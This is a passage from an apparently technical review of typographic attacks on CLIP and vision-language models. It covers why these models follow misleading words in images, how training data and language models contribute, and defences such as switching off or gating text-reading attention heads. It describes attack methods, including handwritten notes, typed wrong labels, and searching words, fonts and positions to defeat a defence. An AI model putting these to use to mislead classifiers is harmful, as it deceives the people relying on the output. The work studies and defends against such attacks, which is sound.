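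OpenAI's CLIP came before the loop and is still more easily misled than any of these models, so the loop can't be the original cause. Captions that repeat written text must already have been common enough on the web to teach CLIP to read, and selection by CLIP score probably then increased their share.

### Training models on chosen captions

Counts of repeated text can't prove that it teaches models to read, because a model might learn to read from something else in the same data. Lin and colleagues tested the cause by training new models on different selections of LAION-2B, keeping the model design, training settings and number of pairs the same. With 12 million pairs, the models classified ImageNet photographs with these accuracies:

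| Training images | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| Only images without text | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| Only images with text | 12.9% | 12.9% |

The models trained on images with text were much worse at recognising objects but best at reading. The researchers measured reading by the average similarity between a plain image of a word and the same word as a caption. In a repeat of the experiment with 3 million pairs from CC12M, a ResNet scored 0.121 when trained on images without text, 0.186 when trained on a random selection and 0.220 when trained on images with text. Only the choice of pairs differed, so it must have caused the difference in reading.

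Lin and colleagues then tested the effect of text in images separately from the effect of repeating it in captions. A ResNet trained on 3 million LAION images containing text that shared no exact words with their captions reached 19.3% on ImageNet, close to the 20.4% for a random selection. When at least 30% of the words in every caption appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 3.1%. But reading did not keep improving as the overlap increased. They suggest this was because captions with more overlap were shorter.

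An experiment by Maini and colleagues suggests that much of the large loss of object recognition came from what the text-heavy images didn't show, rather than from learning to read. Images whose captions mostly repeat their text tend to be posters, covers and slides, which may show few of the objects in ImageNet. To control the images' content more closely, the researchers started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and added image-caption pairs of one type at a time. Adding unrelated pictures with the caption printed on them lowered accuracy about as much as adding mislabelled pictures did. Printing the caption on pictures that also showed what it described did no harm.

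Even so, a model trained on pictures with their captions printed on them might rely on that text and still do well on ordinary photographs. Neither study tested its models with misleading words. Their retraining experiments therefore show what teaches a model to read and what weakens its object recognition, but not what makes it prefer a written word to an object.

Better reading doesn't necessarily mean a stronger preference for text. On Lin and colleagues' reading measure, a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B scored 0.368 and OpenAI's CLIP scored 0.317. But at the same model size, handwritten notes misled the LAION version less, with an accuracy of 74.7% compared with 60.8% for OpenAI's. Similarity scores from two models aren't on a common scale, so the LAION model may not read better, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that the best reader is the most easily misled.

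### Learning to read without repeated captions

Repeated captions are not the only way for an image encoder to learn to represent text. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained encoders on images alone. They then froze each encoder and trained a language model to answer questions from its output. For questions about charts, documents and written text, the average scores were:

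| Encoder and training data | Score |
|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 36.1% |
| Image-only, all images | 26.8% |
| Image-only, the 50.3% of images that contain text | 33.2% |
| Image-only, the 1.3% that show charts, tables or documents | 40.4% |

All four encoders had 2 billion parameters, and the three image-only ones each processed 2 billion examples, repeating images where necessary. When the encoders were trained on all the images, captions clearly helped. But an image-only encoder trained on enough documents did better than CLIP, so it must have preserved the shapes of letters well enough for the language model to read them. The language model could have learned to link those shapes to words during its training.

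These image-only encoders could be used to test directly whether captions cause the preference for written text. If captions are the cause, a generative model built on an image-only encoder should follow misleading words less than a CLIP-based model that reads equally well. Fan and colleagues measured how well models read, but didn't test them on images where the text conflicts with other visual evidence.

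A small observation from medicine also suggests that text in the training images matters. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, who mainly studied general-purpose CLIP models, also compared a melanoma model with one for X-rays. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify a word added to the picture, using only the class token. This was easier in the X-ray model. They suggest that the reason may be the printed markers common on X-rays, such as an "R" for the right side of the body. (A heading in their figure states the opposite result, but the text and the figure's caption agree on this one.)

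This evidence is only suggestive, because the two models differ in more than the markers and nobody retrained the X-ray model without them. The melanoma model also started from a general CLIP model that could already read, so it may have lost some of that ability while training on pictures of skin. And if many X-rays carry the same "R", reading it does little to identify the right caption, so it isn't obvious why contrastive training would reward it.

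### How training data has changed

Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to reduce the influence of written text on the data for contrastive models. Maini and colleagues cover the text in each image before calculating its CLIP score, discard the lowest-scoring half of the pairs, and train on the original, uncovered images. They compared this with a method that differed only in leaving the text visible during scoring. On a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, a ResNet reached an ImageNet accuracy of 26.3% with no further filtering, 25.7% when the text was visible during scoring, and 32.5% when it was covered.

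*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) proposes the simpler method of scoring mirror images. OpenAI trained CLIP without mirrored pictures, so CLIP has difficulty reading reversed letters but can still recognize a mirrored lighthouse.

These methods should reduce the reward for reading, but they don't remove it. Among the 500 hand-sorted pairs, a filter that covered the text before scoring removed 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the text matched the caption, but kept 46 of the 96 in which the picture matched it too. A model can still learn to read from pairs like these. Lin and colleagues went further and discarded every image in which their program found text. A model trained on 107 million of the remaining pairs scored only 0.163 on their reading measure. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP, which had almost four times as many training pairs.

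Another option is to keep the images and remove only the writing. *Less is More* (2023) found text in about 40% of a set of 1.1 billion training images. It compared training on the full set, the 0.7 billion images without text, a random 0.7 billion, and the full set with the text blurred. Blurring keeps the objects and captions the same, which matters because images with text tend to show different things from images without it. The paper concluded that removing text regions makes training more efficient and the model more robust.

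Synthetic captions could train a model either to read text or to recognise objects. Some researchers replace web captions with ones written by BLIP, a model that can describe images. If BLIP describes the *Salt Road* cover as a book with a lighthouse on it, the pair rewards recognising the lighthouse, but if it copies the title, the pair again rewards reading. BLIP's choice may depend on its own training. Lin and colleagues trained versions of BLIP on 3 million pairs each and tested them on captions that require reading. The version trained only on images with text scored 92.1, and the one trained only on images without text scored 41.5.

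Developers of generative models have deliberately added more training data for reading, such as the tens of millions of OCR samples used to train Qwen3-VL. This probably makes the models read better, but it doesn't have to strengthen their preference for text. A contrastive model gets no instructions, so when a caption repeats the text in an image, training rewards the model for matching the two. A generative model can be asked to read the text in some examples and, in others, to answer a question about an object in a picture that also contains text. Training on both could teach the model to use text selectively, whereas training on reading alone might teach it to report whatever words it finds.

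The results so far are mixed. The largest LLaVA-1.6 was the best reader in its family and the hardest to mislead, but it also had a different language model. Despite its OCR training, Qwen3-VL-8B often gave the written colour in a Stroop test when the question was in the image. Teker and colleagues found that SigLIP-2 identified the ink colour even less often than the much older CLIP, so newer encoders aren't necessarily less influenced by text. To isolate the effect of OCR data, researchers would have to train the same generative model with and without it, then test both versions with misleading words.

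There is some evidence that reading can interfere with other visual tasks in these models. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) removed the internal signal for written text from Qwen3-VL-4B and found that its counting improved by up to 6.9 percentage points.

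## Whether the language model gives text extra weight

A generative model might follow a misleading word in an image because of its language model rather than its vision encoder. Language models learn mostly from text, so they could give extra weight to any evidence in words. Most studies of this idea put the misleading text in the prompt, not in the image. Their results apply to a sign or a label only if the language model treats a word encoded as image vectors much like a typed one.

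The language model can't explain the whole preference for text, because handwritten notes also mislead CLIP, which doesn't use a language model to answer. But a language model could still strengthen or weaken a preference that begins in the encoder.

### Blind faith in text

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten generative models a question, an image and a passage of prompt text that was correct, wrong or irrelevant. They looked at questions where a model gave different answers from the image alone and from the passage alone. Their text preference ratio is the share of answers that matched the passage, out of all those that matched either source.

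When wrong passages accompanied photographs, the ratio was 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 29.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 27.1% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for Claude Sonnet, even though the prompt warned that the passage might contain errors. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79.5% without a passage to 28.7% with a wrong one. Deng and colleagues called this "blind faith in text" and suggested that it comes from training on far more pure text than text with images.

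Another of their tasks used scanned documents, so the answer in the image was itself written text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B still gave the passage's answer 87.8% of the time, while Claude Sonnet did so 3.2% of the time. A simple preference for words over pictures would not explain why a model favored the typed words over the scanned ones. One difference is that GPT-4o had written the passages to make the answer plain, whereas the models had to find it in the document.

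Resistance to text in the prompt also doesn't seem to increase with resistance to text in the image. The ratio for photographs fell to 74.4% in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, but in SCAM that version was no harder to mislead with handwritten words than the smaller one.

### How the evidence adds up

A model could follow a passage because the passage is clearer than the image or because the model gives text more weight, and a preference ratio can't separate these two explanations. Barua and colleagues tried to separate them with a method from research on human perception. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes how people combine sight and touch by relying more on whichever is currently more reliable, so they rely mainly on touch when what they see becomes noisy.

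For each question, Barua and colleagues fixed two answers, one supported by the passage and one by the image. They measured the model's log-odds for the text answer over the image answer, log(P(text answer) / P(image answer)), under four conditions. A positive score means the model favours the text answer.

| What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Question only | π₀ |
| Question and passage | s_T |
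| Question and image | s_V |
| Question, passage and image | s_J |

The first score is the model's prior preference. The evidence from each source is how far that source alone moves the score:

e_T = s_T − π₀

e_V = s_V − π₀

By Bayes' rule, new evidence adds to the log-odds. If the passage and the image are independent sources of information about the answer, their contributions add up, so s_J should equal e_T + e_V + π₀. To allow for bias, Barua and colleagues gave each source a weight:

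s_J = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

A weight of 1 means a source counts as much in combination as it does alone. If β_T is larger than β_V, the model weights text more heavily than the strength of the evidence justifies.

They tested four open models on 2,765 questions, with six levels of blur in the image and six levels of randomly replaced words in the passage. For each model and dataset, they estimated the two weights from the 11 conditions in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the answers to new questions in the 25 conditions in which both sources were degraded. The equation explained 80% to 86% of the variation in the scores for three models and 69% for Gemma 3 4B.

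A simpler rule, in which the model just follows the more decisive source, explained 22 to 35 percentage points less of the variation, and setting both weights to 1 explained 14 to 32 points less. Letting the sources interact explained almost no additional variation. The same weights also worked when the researchers blacked out pixels instead of blurring them and rewrote the passages to give weaker support instead of scrambling them.

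Qwen3.5-4B shows how a model can follow text while giving images more weight. On questions about real-world scenes, its weights were 0.477 for text and 0.707 for images. With clean inputs, the average evidence was 4.768 from the passage and −1.653 from the image, and the average prior was −0.102. For a question with these average values, the equation gives:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Passage | 0.477 × 4.768 = 2.27 |
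| Image | 0.707 × (−1.653) = −1.17 |
| Prior | −0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 |

A score of 1.00 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% probability of the text answer. If the passage were only as strong as the image, its contribution would be 0.79 and the total −0.48, so the probability would drop to 38% and the image's answer would be more likely. With the original evidence and both weights at 1, the text answer would have a 95% probability. This model therefore follows the passage less than its responses to each source alone would justify.

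The passages provided stronger evidence than the images for every model and dataset, but the weights varied:

| Model | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4 to 2.7 | 1.06 to 1.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.4 to 3.8 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.4 to 2.9 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.9 to 3.1 | 0.56 to 0.65 |

Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text more weight on all three datasets, and the 7-billion-parameter version weighted text and images about equally. So most of the "blind faith" in prompt text seems to come from the strength of the passages.

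However, "evidence" here means the model's own response to a source, so a model that accepted any passage without question would show very strong text evidence and no measured bias. The equation can detect extra weight given to text when it competes with an image, but not whether the passage justified such a strong response.

If the language model favoured words whether they came as text or in an image, images of documents should share the advantage, and the weight ratio should be lower for documents than for photographs. It was lower for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, at 1.06 compared with about 1.44 for the two sets of photographs, and slightly lower for Gemma. It was slightly higher for GLM, and for Qwen3.5 it fell between the ratios for the two sets of photographs. This is weak evidence either way, because the datasets differ in other ways and the researchers had shrunk the documents to about a fifteenth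 of their original pixels.

### The same kind of text, typed and pictured

In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) typed one arithmetic problem into the prompt, showed the model a different one as black text in an image, and checked which problem's answer it favoured. They then made one of the two problems harder to read, by blurring the image or corrupting the typed characters, and measured how far the model shifted towards the other.

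Five of six open models shifted more when the typed problem was degraded than when the image was. For Idefics3-8B, the median shift in log-probability per token was 4.84 with the typed problem degraded and 0.75 with the image degraded. Several models already favoured the typed problem when both were clean, which may be why degrading the image had so little effect.

The pattern reversed when the image was a chart and the prompt contained a short report that gave a different answer to the same question. All six models shifted more when the image was degraded. For Idefics3-8B, the figures were 7.38 for the chart and 4.48 for the report. GPT-5.6-Luna's answers showed both patterns.

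Replacing each chart with a picture of a table containing the same numbers didn't change the direction of the effect. Like the pictured arithmetic problems, a table is written text, but the models responded to it as they did to a chart. Being written text therefore doesn't determine how much the models depend on a source. The chart and arithmetic tasks differ in several ways, including whether both sources address the same question, and Ghosh and colleagues don't identify which difference causes the reversal. Blur and corrupted characters may also do different amounts of damage, although the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each reduced accuracy on its own.

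### Attention per token and in total

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, looked for text dominance in the attention that models give to each part of the input while writing an answer. Their index compares the average text token with the average image token:

index = (attention to text ÷ number of text tokens) ÷ (attention to image ÷ number of image tokens)

An index above 1 means that the average text token receives more attention. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering questions from the MMMU-Pro benchmark, it rose from 2.3 in the first two layers to 33.1 in the last two. These are the averages for the last two layers:

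| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 119 | 3,584 |
| Total attention | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| Attention per token | 0.50% | 0.015% |

The average text token received about 33 times as much attention as the average image token, but the image as a whole received slightly more than the text.

Wu and colleagues attribute the high index to dilution. An encoder may turn a picture into thousands of tokens, many of which carry nearly the same information, and these tokens share a fixed total of attention, so each receives very little. To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the non-text tokens up to ten times without adding information. The late-layer index rose from 1.16 to 8.70 in an audio model and from 0.20 to 1.35 in a model that reads graphs (networks of connected items). The researchers didn't try this with images.

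Dilution can raise the index without reducing the image's share of attention. For example, a layer might have two attention heads, one attending only to 100 text tokens and the other only to 500 image tokens. Text and image each receive half the attention, and the index is 5. If the encoder splits the same image into 5,000 tokens, each still receives half, but the index rises to 50.

A source's share of attention doesn't show how much it influences the answer either, because that also depends on what information each head moves and what later layers do with it. Text positions can also carry visual information by the time the model answers. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) traced how visual information moves through eleven open models by replacing parts of the models' internal activity. Between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers, evidence from the picture reached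 the position where the model writes its answer. In some models, more than half of the picture's effect passed through the words of the question. Attention in the last two layers comes after most of this transfer.

Wu and colleagues say that the index doesn't measure causes, and one of their results shows that models with about the same index can differ in accuracy. When they removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, the late-layer index fell from 15.6 to about 3.5, whether they removed tokens at random or kept the most informative ones. Accuracy fell from 33.2% to 30.3% with random removal but rose slightly to 33.7% with informed selection.

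Second, Wu and colleagues sorted questions by the index and removed the images. Accuracy fell from 30% to 10% in the fifth of questions with the highest index and rose from 15% to 20% in the fifth with the lowest. They conclude that the model neglects images on the questions that most depend on them. But accuracy could fall that far only if the model had been using the images, so images apparently had the most influence where their tokens received the least attention. The accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the groups were small.

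The index suggests that a language model would pay less attention to written text in an image, not more. A word on a sign reaches the model as image tokens, so dilution would reduce attention to the sign along with the rest of the picture. Dilution might help explain why a model follows a typed passage over a photograph, but not why it answers "iPod" when the note and the apple are both in the image.

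### Finding the evidence and answering against it

If the language model overrides visual evidence, a vision-language model should sometimes find the right evidence and still give the wrong answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' attention with regions that people had marked as containing the answer. In deeper layers, the models attended much more to those regions than to the rest of the image, even when they answered incorrectly.

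The researchers then used this attention to darken the rest of the picture and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points across eight models. Telling the models to attend to the visual evidence made almost no difference.

All four test sets asked about text in documents, receipts, infographics or photographs, so the evidence the models failed to use was largely written text. This counts against the idea that a language model readily accepts anything in words. But the models may still have misread the text, since a model can attend to the right place and misread what is there, and darkening the surroundings may make the text easier to read. The researchers also took the attention for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 from Qwen2.5-VL, so the largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, partly reflects where a different model attended.

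In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models directly about what they recognized in a picture. In one picture, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model must complete the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach." Without the picture, a language model tends to fill the blank with "volleyball". The researchers also asked whether soccer was being played, who was playing each sport, and whether the women were playing volleyball or the men soccer.

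Models occasionally answered all these questions correctly but still completed the sentence wrongly. When they had answered every question correctly, accuracy across five models ranged from 89.9% to 95.6% if the language model strongly favored a wrong word, and from 92.6% to 98.3% if it favored one less strongly. Every model did worse in the first case, by 1.8 to 7.8 points, although some comparisons involved only about 50 cases.

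Most of the errors appeared earlier. When Gemma 3 4B kept the wrong word after seeing the picture, it had rejected the misleading descriptions in only 16.1% of cases, compared with 59.8% when it corrected itself. So it usually hadn't recognized that the women weren't playing volleyball, and the language model didn't have to override a complete understanding of the scene. A tendency to say "yes" could also produce this result, because the right answer to every question about the misleading descriptions was "no".

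Fang and colleagues also reworded sentences to weaken the wrong expectation without changing the meaning, for example replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her". This could change the model's answer, but they selected the examples to show that it can, so the examples don't show how often it does.

When a picture contradicts what a model expects, the model usually follows the picture. Vankadaru and DuTell used pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model expects a parrot. They kept only cases in which the model preferred the expected answer without the picture. With the picture, the eleven models gave the answer it supported in 64% to 82% of cases. A clearer image and a weaker expectation each made that answer more likely in ten of the models, but together the two factors accounted for only 3% to 10% of the deviance, a measure of error in predicting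 which answer the model gives.

That seems much worse than the 69% to 86% that Barua and colleagues report, but the two analyses differ. Barua and colleagues measured how strongly each image moved the model, while Vankadaru and DuTell used the amount of blur or noise, which is a poor measure of how recognisable a particular eagle is. Also, one study scores continuous preferences and the other scores final choices.

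These conflicts show that expectations from language can affect an answer even when the model has recognised what is in the picture, but none of them involves a misleading written word. Such a word might work in the same way, by making the model more likely to give that word as its answer, but the vision encoder would have to process it first.

### Bias or reasonable weighting

Following written text can be sensible. If a jar of white powder is labeled "salt", the label is better evidence of what's inside than the powder's appearance. Words in web images also usually fit the caption, as the sample sorted by Maini and colleagues showed, so it would make sense for a model trained on such images to use them.

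That reasoning is less convincing when the object is in plain view. In SCAM, LLaVA-1.6 7B identified nearly every object when the writing was covered, but often chose the handwritten word when it was visible. If the model could recognize a clock that reliably, for example, an unrelated word on a note should hardly have affected its answer. However, high accuracy with the writing covered doesn't show that the model had strong evidence for the clock. It had to choose between the clock and an object that wasn't there, so even weak evidence would have been enough.

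Researchers could separate the two readings by applying the method of Barua and colleagues to a word and an object in the same photograph. They would measure the model's preference between "taxi" and "clock" with the word hidden, the clock hidden, both hidden and both visible. They could then blur the word and the clock separately to estimate a weight for each.

The crucial test would compare the word "taxi" on the note with a small picture of a taxi in its place. The researchers would first hide the clock and adjust the clarity of the word and the picture until both moved the model equally far towards "taxi". If, with the clock visible again, the model chose "taxi" over "clock" more often for the word than for the picture, it would be giving extra weight to text. If it chose "taxi" equally often for both, the word's usual advantage would come from being easier to recognise.

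A further experiment would test whether the model's reliance on the word is justified. Researchers could fine-tune copies of the same model on photographs in which the note correctly names the object 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, and on matching sets that use small pictures instead of words. A reasonable observer would rely less on the note as it became less accurate, to the same degree for words and pictures. A model that kept following inaccurate words after it had stopped following equally inaccurate pictures would be biased towards text.

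## Switching off text-reading heads in CLIP

Switching off a few attention heads in CLIP's vision encoder makes CLIP much less likely to misclassify an image because of a misleading word in it, and barely affects how well it recognises objects in ordinary photographs. Hufe and colleagues showed this with a method called Dyslexify, which they tested on five open CLIP models ranging from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG. Gandelsman and colleagues had already found a head whose output tracks letters, but showing that such heads cause CLIP's mistakes requires an intervention such as switching them off.

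### When the word reaches the class token

Hufe and colleagues typed a wrong class name at a random place on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and called the result ImageNet-100-Typo. At each layer they trained two linear probes, simple classifiers that see only the class token. One had to name the object and the other the written word. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the class token h:

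score = w · h + b

If a probe succeeds, the class token contains the information in a form that later layers could easily use, though they may not use it.

The object probe improved gradually across layers. The word probe did badly in the first half of the network, then improved abruptly and passed 99% by the last layer in all five models. Both probes tended to do better after an attention step and worse after the small network that follows it, so the researchers looked for the cause among the attention heads.

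### How Dyslexify chooses heads

The researchers gave each head a score for how much it attends to text. They put words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs, so they knew which patches contained text, and recorded how the class token divided its attention in each head. For one image, the score is:

attention to text patches ÷ attention to all patches

They added these scores up over all the images. The score ignores any attention the class token gives to itself. If the class token gives 40% of its attention to itself, 45% to the text patches and 15% to the other patches, the score is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. If the text fills the bottom two rows of a 14-by-14 grid, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the patches scores 0.14.

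Most heads in ViT-B showed no preference for text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network. The word probe's performance began to rise steeply only after the layers that contain these heads.

A head that attends to text may not affect the model's answer, or it may also carry information about objects. Hufe and colleagues therefore tested the heads one at a time, starting with the highest score. They skipped a head if switching it off didn't improve accuracy on the misleading images. Otherwise, they added it to the set of heads to switch off. The search ended after ten skips in a row, or when adding a head would have put accuracy on ordinary images at least one percentage point below the original model's.

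Switching off a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. Each layer adds its heads' outputs to the class token, so this removes one term from the sum. The head still contributes to the patch positions, so information about the letters remains there, but the class token no longer receives it through that head.

### Accuracy with the heads switched off

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, with and without misleading words. The last column is for a simpler defence, in which a text-detection program finds and blurs the words before CLIP processes the image.

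| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary images, original | Ordinary images, heads off | Misleading words, original | Misleading words, heads off | Misleading words, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 (5.6%) | 74.4% | 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 (10.1%) | 79.8% | 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 (6.2%) | 83.7% | 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 (6.0%) | 83.2% | 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
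| ViT-bigG | 26 (4.5%) | 85.1% | 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

The percentages of heads are based on 12 heads per layer. The four larger models have 16, so their true percentages are about a quarter lower.

Switching off the heads restored between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the misleading words. The researchers had chosen the heads using the same kind of typed label, so photographs of objects with sticky notes are a more independent test. On three collections made up largely of such pictures, accuracy rose by between 9 and 31 points. On ordinary pictures of food and aircraft, accuracy changed by less than a point for most models. ViT-L lost 1.2 points on food and 1.7 on aircraft. The aircraft loss may have occurred because the model could no longer use helpful lettering, since many aircraft have an airline's name on the side.

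Blurring did better than switching off heads in every model, and by almost 11 points in ViT-G. It changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 0.3 points. Its main drawback is that the detector has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once. The gap suggests that the chosen heads don't account for all of the text's influence.

Switching off the heads as well as blurring the images was never more than 0.02 points better than blurring alone. If switching off the heads improved object recognition in general, it should have helped on blurred images too, so its benefit apparently comes from blocking the text.

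Hufe and colleagues also compared Dyslexify with Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method that adds a learned token to every caption and leaves the image encoder unchanged. In ViT-L, Dyslexify did better on two of the three sticky-note collections. On the third, Defense-Prefix raised accuracy from 50.6% to 82.8%, while Dyslexify raised it to only 60.6%. A change to the captions could help that much only if the image embedding still contained information about the object.

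The Dyslexify paper does not test attacks designed to defeat its method. It argues that this isn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise a written word. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works.

### Turning the heads up and down

In another test, the researchers kept the chosen heads on and changed how much each attends to the image. They set the class token's attention to itself to a value α and rescaled its attention to the patches to fill the rest:

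new attention to a patch = (1 − α) × old attention to that patch ÷ old attention to all patches

For example, a head might give 20% of its attention to the class token, 60% to text patches and 20% to other patches. With α at 0.9, the class token gets 90%, the text patches 7.5% and the other patches 2.5%. The ratio between text and other patches stays the same, but the head passes on much less information from the image patches.

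Raising α made the misleading words less effective, and lowering it, which makes the heads take in more of the image, made them more effective. (The figure caption reverses the direction, but the equation and the written results agree.) The second result is good evidence of the heads' role, because damaging a network can change its answers in many ways, and here the same heads could also strengthen the word's influence.

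The highest-scoring of these heads in ViT-B seems to make a similar adjustment by itself. It attends more to the patches when an image contains text and more to the class token when it doesn't. It also attended more to the patches in a few ordinary ImageNet photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices. When an image with an added word is compared with one without, the head's total attention to the patches is higher for the image with the word about 89% of the time.

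### Misleading words on pictures of skin

Hufe and colleagues repeated the procedure on WhyLesionCLIP, a skin-lesion classifier built on ViT-L. They typed wrong diagnoses onto images from four datasets and used ISIC2019 to choose a new set of heads.

| Dataset | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, heads off | Misleading, original | Misleading, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
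| Melanoma | 84.1% | 84.4% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 32.5% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 40.2% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

Switching off the heads worked best on the melanoma set, where it restored 19.3 of the 22 lost points on images that were not used to choose the heads. On HAM10k, where the model chooses between seven diagnoses, it restored less than a third of the loss. The text was added digitally to existing images, so the experiment shows that text can mislead a medical model, but not how often real clinical images would contain a misleading diagnosis.

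### Text in the patches

The word reaches the class token late, but the encoder may process it much earlier in the patches. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this by intervening on connections between components instead of whole heads. For each of 13 misleading words, they compared images with and without the word. They replaced the signal in one connection at a time with the signal from the image without the word, and selected the connections where this noticeably changed the result. They then estimated how the word shifted the signals in those connections at each patch position, and subtracted that shift.

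With large text, the share of images that a small CLIP model labelled with the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy rose only from 34.7% to 50.0%, so many images that no longer got the written label were still mislabelled. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the text was on a frame around the picture, that accuracy fell more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Switching off random sets of connections of the same size did not have the same effect.

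The intervention also worked when Żukowska and colleagues restricted it to early layers. This is compatible with the late-layer heads in Dyslexify, because Hufe and colleagues measured and changed only the class token. The patches must contain information about the letters before a later head can move it to the class token. Żukowska and colleagues also found that circuits for the same object overlapped only partly when extracted from different samples, which they take as a sign that CLIP has several routes to the same answer. If CLIP also has several routes for recognizing written words, switching off one set of heads would leave other routes intact.

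### What a head passes on

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues tried to find text-reading heads using the content of each head's output rather than just its attention weights. They trained a sparse dictionary for each head in the last fifth of the layers. The dictionary turns the head's output, 64 numbers in ViT-B, into 16 times as many features. Only a few features can be active at once, which encourages each one to represent one recognisable thing. The dictionaries learn without labels, by using the active features to predict what the whole attention layer will add to its input.

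*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) had already used learned features to defend CLIP against typographic attacks. The researchers found that 10% to 15% of the features in deeper layers could steer the model, but they didn't identify the heads responsible for reading. When each head has its own dictionary, every feature belongs to a known head.

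Liu and colleagues then scored the heads in two ways. One is the clarity score, which is the average cosine similarity, in CLIP's embedding space, between every pair of the images that most activate a feature. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images look alike, while a feature for text scores low because it might respond to a product label, a watermark and a clock face. They averaged the scores of each head's features and selected the heads whose average was more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

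The text attribution score instead measures whether a feature's activity comes from text patches. For patch j, the attribution is:

attribution = a_j × (g_j − b)

Here a_j is the attention the patch receives, g_j is how strongly the patch's contribution matches the feature, and b is the attention-weighted average of g over all positions. The result is the rate at which the feature's activity would rise if the head attended more to that patch. If b is 2, a patch with 30% of the attention and a match of 5 gets 0.3 × (5 − 2) = 0.9. A patch with the same attention and a match of 1 gets −0.3, which counts as zero. The final score divides the average for text patches by the sum of the averages for text and non-text patches, so it runs from 0 to 1.

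Neither score needs object labels. The text attribution score needs images with text in a known place, and the researchers chose its threshold on a small set of misleading images. The clarity score needs only ordinary pictures, but it uses CLIP to measure their similarity, and CLIP rates pictures containing the same word as similar. When the researchers added one of five words to each scoring image, the rank correlation between the clarity score and the effect of suppressing each head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B and from 0.28 to 0 in ViT-H. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, a model trained without captions, avoided the problem.

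### Suppressing heads only when they respond

To suppress the selected heads, Liu and colleagues set α to 1, so that each head passes on only information already in the class token. They also tried a gated version that acts only when a head responds unusually strongly. For each head, it compares the size of the head's contribution to the class token with its usual size on images without text:

z = (size on this image − mean size) ÷ standard deviation

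If z is above a threshold, the model suppresses the head for that image. The best thresholds were between 0.25 and 1.5, depending on the model and the score.

The table shows average accuracies for five CLIP models. The three middle columns cover the collections that mostly show sticky notes. The last column covers a synthetic set, in which an image-editing model added misleading words as neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other kinds of text.

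| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Dyslexify, as rerun by Liu and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text attribution score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Clarity score, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
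| Text attribution score, gated | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

The new methods usually did better than Dyslexify, though the comparison depends partly on how one runs it. Hufe and colleagues' own figures average 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the three middle collections, and the last is higher than any result in the table.

In ViT-bigG, suppressing the heads chosen by clarity score lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 85.4% to 82.1%, a loss of 3.3 points, which is larger than the average. Gating reduced this loss to about 0.4 points but weakened the protection. The model's accuracy on the Disentangling photographs was 83.1% without gating and 74.4% with it.

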